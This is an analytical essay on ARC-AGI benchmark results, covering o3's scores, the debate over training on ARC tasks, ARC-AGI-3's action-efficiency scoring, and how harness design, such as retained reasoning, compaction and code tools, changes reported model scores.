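The reply was that a training set is meant for training. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it said the set was meant to teach the core knowledge that the tasks require. Even Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under its rules. Rythm Garg of OpenAI added that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that OpenAI had done no separate fine-tuning for them, and that the team hadn't been thinking about ARC while training the model.

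That answers the charge of cheating but doesn't show how much the practice raised the score. Chollet's 2019 formula counts practice on ARC tasks as experience whether or not the rules allow it. Practice on three hundred tasks is a poor explanation for 75.7% on its own, since the MIT and Cornell team had reached only 47.5% with 400,000 synthetic tasks. But a large model may learn more from each example than a small one, and reinforcement learning can have a model attempt the same puzzle many times. OpenAI could have resolved the question by lending ARC Prize a version not trained on ARC tasks, and testing it on 100 tasks with six samples each would have cost very little.

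A year later, the comparison would have been hard to run even with a company's help, because a model can learn from ARC puzzles published across the internet even if its developer never trained it on ARC specifically. After noticing ARC's colours in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, ARC Prize concluded that training on large amounts of public ARC data was helping models with the hidden tasks, which were too similar to the public ones. It called this a new kind of overfitting, because the models weren't memorizing answers and could still adapt to tasks they hadn't seen.

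### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model could take images as well as text, that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and that it had less test-time compute available. It also reports that OpenAI hadn't trained the model directly on ARC tasks, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely. The released model was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

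ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private tasks of both ARC-AGI-1 and the new ARC-AGI-2, together with a cheaper model, o4-mini:

| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| o4-mini, medium | 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| o4-mini, low | 21% | 1.6% | $0.05 |

The fall from 75.7% to 53% doesn't show how much training on ARC had helped, because OpenAI had also changed the model's size, compute and product tuning, and any of these could have lowered the score. The medium run also returned answers for only 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong.

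At high effort, o3 left so many tasks unanswered that ARC Prize kept the results off the leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-1, it answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. The 82% overstates o3's performance relative to o3-preview, because the tasks it answered were easier than the full set. The tasks it left unanswered tended to be ones that the lower settings also failed, and the answers it returned first were more often correct.

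ARC Prize found that o3 often used more tokens at high effort than at medium to reach the same answer. It was still impressed by the medium setting, because systems that write a single chain of thought had clustered around 30% on ARC-AGI-1. It suggested that o3 might be using an improved form of sampling, but this time called the idea speculative. It concluded that ARC-AGI-2 remained unsolved and that solving it would need new ideas.

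In December, Chollet had predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Scores fell much further than he suggested, with the released o3 staying below 3%. For o3-preview at its lower compute level, ARC Prize estimated 4% at about $200 per task, an estimate it says rests on partial testing and o1-pro pricing. It published no ARC-AGI-2 score for the 1,024-sample version, so nobody has tested Chollet's exact forecast. The Decoder gives an average of 60% for people without special training, although it had earlier reported that a panel of people together solved every task, at about $17 per task.

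The results also don't support some critics' view that the forecast itself proved o3's gains came entirely from practice on ARC. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, so familiarity with the puzzles should have helped there too, yet o3-preview's estimated lead over the released model was only one to three tasks out of 120. Both scores are so close to zero that the comparison provides little evidence of how much practice helped on easier puzzles.

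The low scores count more heavily against Chollet's statement that o3 had fixed language models' inability to recombine what they know. ARC-AGI-2 tasks often require several interacting rules, which is where such an ability should be most useful. On this evidence, o3 could put together a new rule when the rule was fairly simple, which GPT-4o mostly couldn't do, but it failed when there were more parts to combine. That was a real but partial improvement, and ARC Prize was right to give most of the credit to the model rather than the budget. Within a year OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models had reached 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best commercial models now score above 95% on both.

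## Harnesses on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 fits into a single request, but an ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds because the model receives the result of each move before choosing the next. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so its only record of earlier moves is what the harness includes in each new request, and whoever writes the harness decides how much to include.

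Sending everything soon becomes impractical. Each picture of a game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. In July 2026 ARC Prize's harness kept at most 175,000 characters of history, enough for about 42 pictures at one character per cell. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game. A model that took the same number of actions would lose the start of the level from its history before finishing it.

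### How ARC Prize scores a game

ARC Prize's measure for these games is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For a single level the score is:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and sets *h* to the middle number, or the higher of the middle two if an even number of people finished.

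Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An AI that takes 25 scores (20/25)² = 64% for the level, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. At 100 actions the score is 4%, the lowest possible for a finished level, because ARC Prize ends an attempt at five times the human figure. The 1.15 limits the reward for an unusually quick solution. (Squaring it gives 132%, although the paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%.)

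A game's score is a weighted average over its levels, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI finished. Oddly, an AI that gets stuck can still outscore one that finishes the game. In a five-level game, an AI that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, while an AI that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%.

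ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from wasteful play. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum critic momom2 objects that the penalty has no good justification, the human baselines are noisy, and the measure is informative mainly for systems already close to human performance. The last point is fair, because a score of 1% could mean that a model understood almost nothing or that it slowly worked through a few early levels.

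Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count, and neither does the money spent. ARC Prize nevertheless argues that action efficiency covers data, time, computation and risk in one number, and that it penalizes brute force. It does penalize guesses made in the game itself, but a system that rebuilds the game as a computer program can try a million moves there without using any actions. RHAE works better as a measure of experience, and it is closer than cost per task to Chollet's 2019 formula, which also counts experience and ignores computation.

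### The argument for a minimal harness

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it gave every model the same few sentences of instructions and no tools. The harness carried the model's reply over to the next turn. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%.

ARC Prize kept the harness minimal because a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. As an extreme example, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Subtler versions might include strategy advice, or tools chosen because they suit this kind of game. ARC Prize wanted to test a model like a person who walks into the testing centre without a briefing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet also argued at launch that ordinary people need no task-specific guidance, so a general intelligence shouldn't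 either.

The paper's main evidence is a test with researchers from Duke University. They built a harness using three public games, and ARC Prize then ran it on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, and that success with an engineered harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

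The first conclusion follows, but the second doesn't. The Decoder called TR87 a known game, but neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as available to the researchers. The harness had therefore transferred to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. It also contained little that was specific to any game. Mainly, it let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. The test was early evidence that poor memory limited the models' performance in at least some games.

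### OpenAI's two settings

By late July the scores had risen, but unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, while Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI found its result puzzling because Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the harness.

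The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed both features using settings in its API. One setting retains the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, *compaction*, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48%. That is well below 100% because the baseline for each level includes only people who finished it.

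In the o3 test, a higher score came with 171 times as much computation. Here the score nearly tripled while the model produced far fewer tokens, so extra thinking can't explain the gain. OpenAI's explanation, that Sol had been repeating work it had already done, is consistent with both changes.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, because Sol's 38.3% is for public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is for semi-private ones. With the official harness on both sets, Sol had scored 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

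ARC Prize first replied that a standardized setup, without provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair. Chollet, as quoted by The Decoder, then accepted general API settings that are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

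Chollet's distinction is better than the one in the launch rules because it depends on what a harness contains. Under those rules, a provider could run any tools behind its API and the result still counted as the model's. If OpenAI had made retained reasoning automatic instead of optional, ARC Prize would presumably have credited the same 25 points to Sol without dispute.

### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

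In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published both sets of results. The *Standard* harness is the same for every provider, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the provider's own features, which for Astra are preserved reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
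|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, the effort setting barely matters. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Standard run at medium effort cost nearly twice as much as the one at maximum, probably because a model that plays badly makes more moves, and each move requires another request.

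In the bottom row, reasoning was switched off, so there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points. The gain in this row therefore more likely came from the adapter's other feature, its handling of old history. This is an inference, because ARC Prize's post has no run with only one of the two features.

Another oddity is that Astra scored twice as high with the Standard harness at no reasoning effort as at low effort. This is possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort the working goes into the private reasoning and disappears. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this, but the saved replies would be a simple way to check.

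### Restored memory or added ability

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by saying that it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed this way. Astra's notes show that deciding what to write down takes skill. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand for operating coloured mechanisms and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The adapter is also harder to inspect than the Standard harness, because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI preserves.

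OpenAI argues that the Standard harness takes away something the model normally has, because OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its own products. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But it also notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so customers can buy the memory along with the model.

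The comparison with people favours OpenAI. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation states that people and AI systems had identical information, including the same instructions and the same list of available actions. People also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. To put a person in Sol's position in July, an experimenter would have to erase that memory before every move and hand over some recent pictures and a few notes. (The match isn't perfect with the adapter either, since people can't recall thousands of coloured cells exactly.)

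So the adapter seems mainly to restore memory. It leaves Astra's weights unchanged and contains no advice about the games. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The 62.7% score is still a valid measure of how well Astra plays when it has to manage its own notes, which is a narrower ability.

Astra's 62.7% is also the right number to compare with earlier Standard scores. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although ARC Prize had used different harnesses for the two. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large improvement in two months.

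All twelve Astra runs exceeded the $10,000 cap, costing about $358,500 in total. ARC Prize still states in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that only systems costing less than the cap appear there, and the post on Astra doesn't explain the exception. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, about a model that scored 1.5%, ARC Prize acknowledged an earlier overrun and announced a hard limit on spending per game.

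A $10,000 limit allows $182 per game over 55 semi-private games. Astra's maximum-effort Standard run averaged $475 per game, and its best adapter run averaged $342. The overspending can't explain the gap between the harnesses, since the Standard harness cost more at every effort level and scored lower. It could explain part of Astra's lead over earlier models if ARC Prize cut those models' games short at a spending limit that it then lifted for Astra.

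At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model works out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

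Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November, ARC Prize's results page listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, despite the policy of labelling each result. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the provider adapter. Comparing that figure with the 7.78% listed for GPT-5.6 would repeat the mistake TNW described.

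### Public games and code tools

ARC Prize lists harnesses built by outsiders separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Submissions must be general-purpose and reproducible, but teams report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores, on the public games. Several scores are close to perfect. Retrodict, which makes the model check each proposed rule against the recorded history before making a move, is listed at 99.9%, at a cost of $654. Memory and code tools don't guarantee a high score, though. ARC Prize's own entry, which used an existing agent program called OpenClaw, had both and scored 5.2% in May.

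Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Its reported scores are 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's experiment, Sol now has three scores on the same public games: 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with memory restored, and 95.35% with Schema. The second increase is much larger than the first, so even with memory restored, Sol still had a lot to gain from writing and testing programs.

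Part of that step comes from Schema's scoring rule. The team first ran Sol at its extra-high setting, then reran at maximum effort any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Because a game's score can vary between runs, keeping the higher one can only raise the total, even if maximum effort is no better than extra-high. ARC Prize runs its official evaluations once.

NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and a coding agent called AVO, which finished all 183 levels. NVIDIA had built the agent to speed up software for its processors, then connected it to the games with new tools. NVIDIA credits the design of the whole system and compares the 100% with a 30% baseline for the model. That baseline appears to be Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, so the two scores differ in both harness and games.

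None of these results can be compared directly with a semi-private score. Developers have been able to study the public games since March, and models may have trained on them. We also can't correct for the difference in difficulty, because ARC Prize has reversed its description of which games are harder. It described the public games as intentionally easier than the hidden ones in the paper, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private set and accepts a difference of up to 15 points as normal.

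Code tools also change the comparison with people. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run programs in a protected environment. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, PRO-LONG keeps the history in an external log and the model retrieves only the parts it needs, which used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar harness. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

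Purpose-built systems can work on hidden games too. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. Kaggle entrants may design everything around the test, so credit for the score goes to the whole system. But the system couldn't have achieved that score by replaying solutions to the public games.
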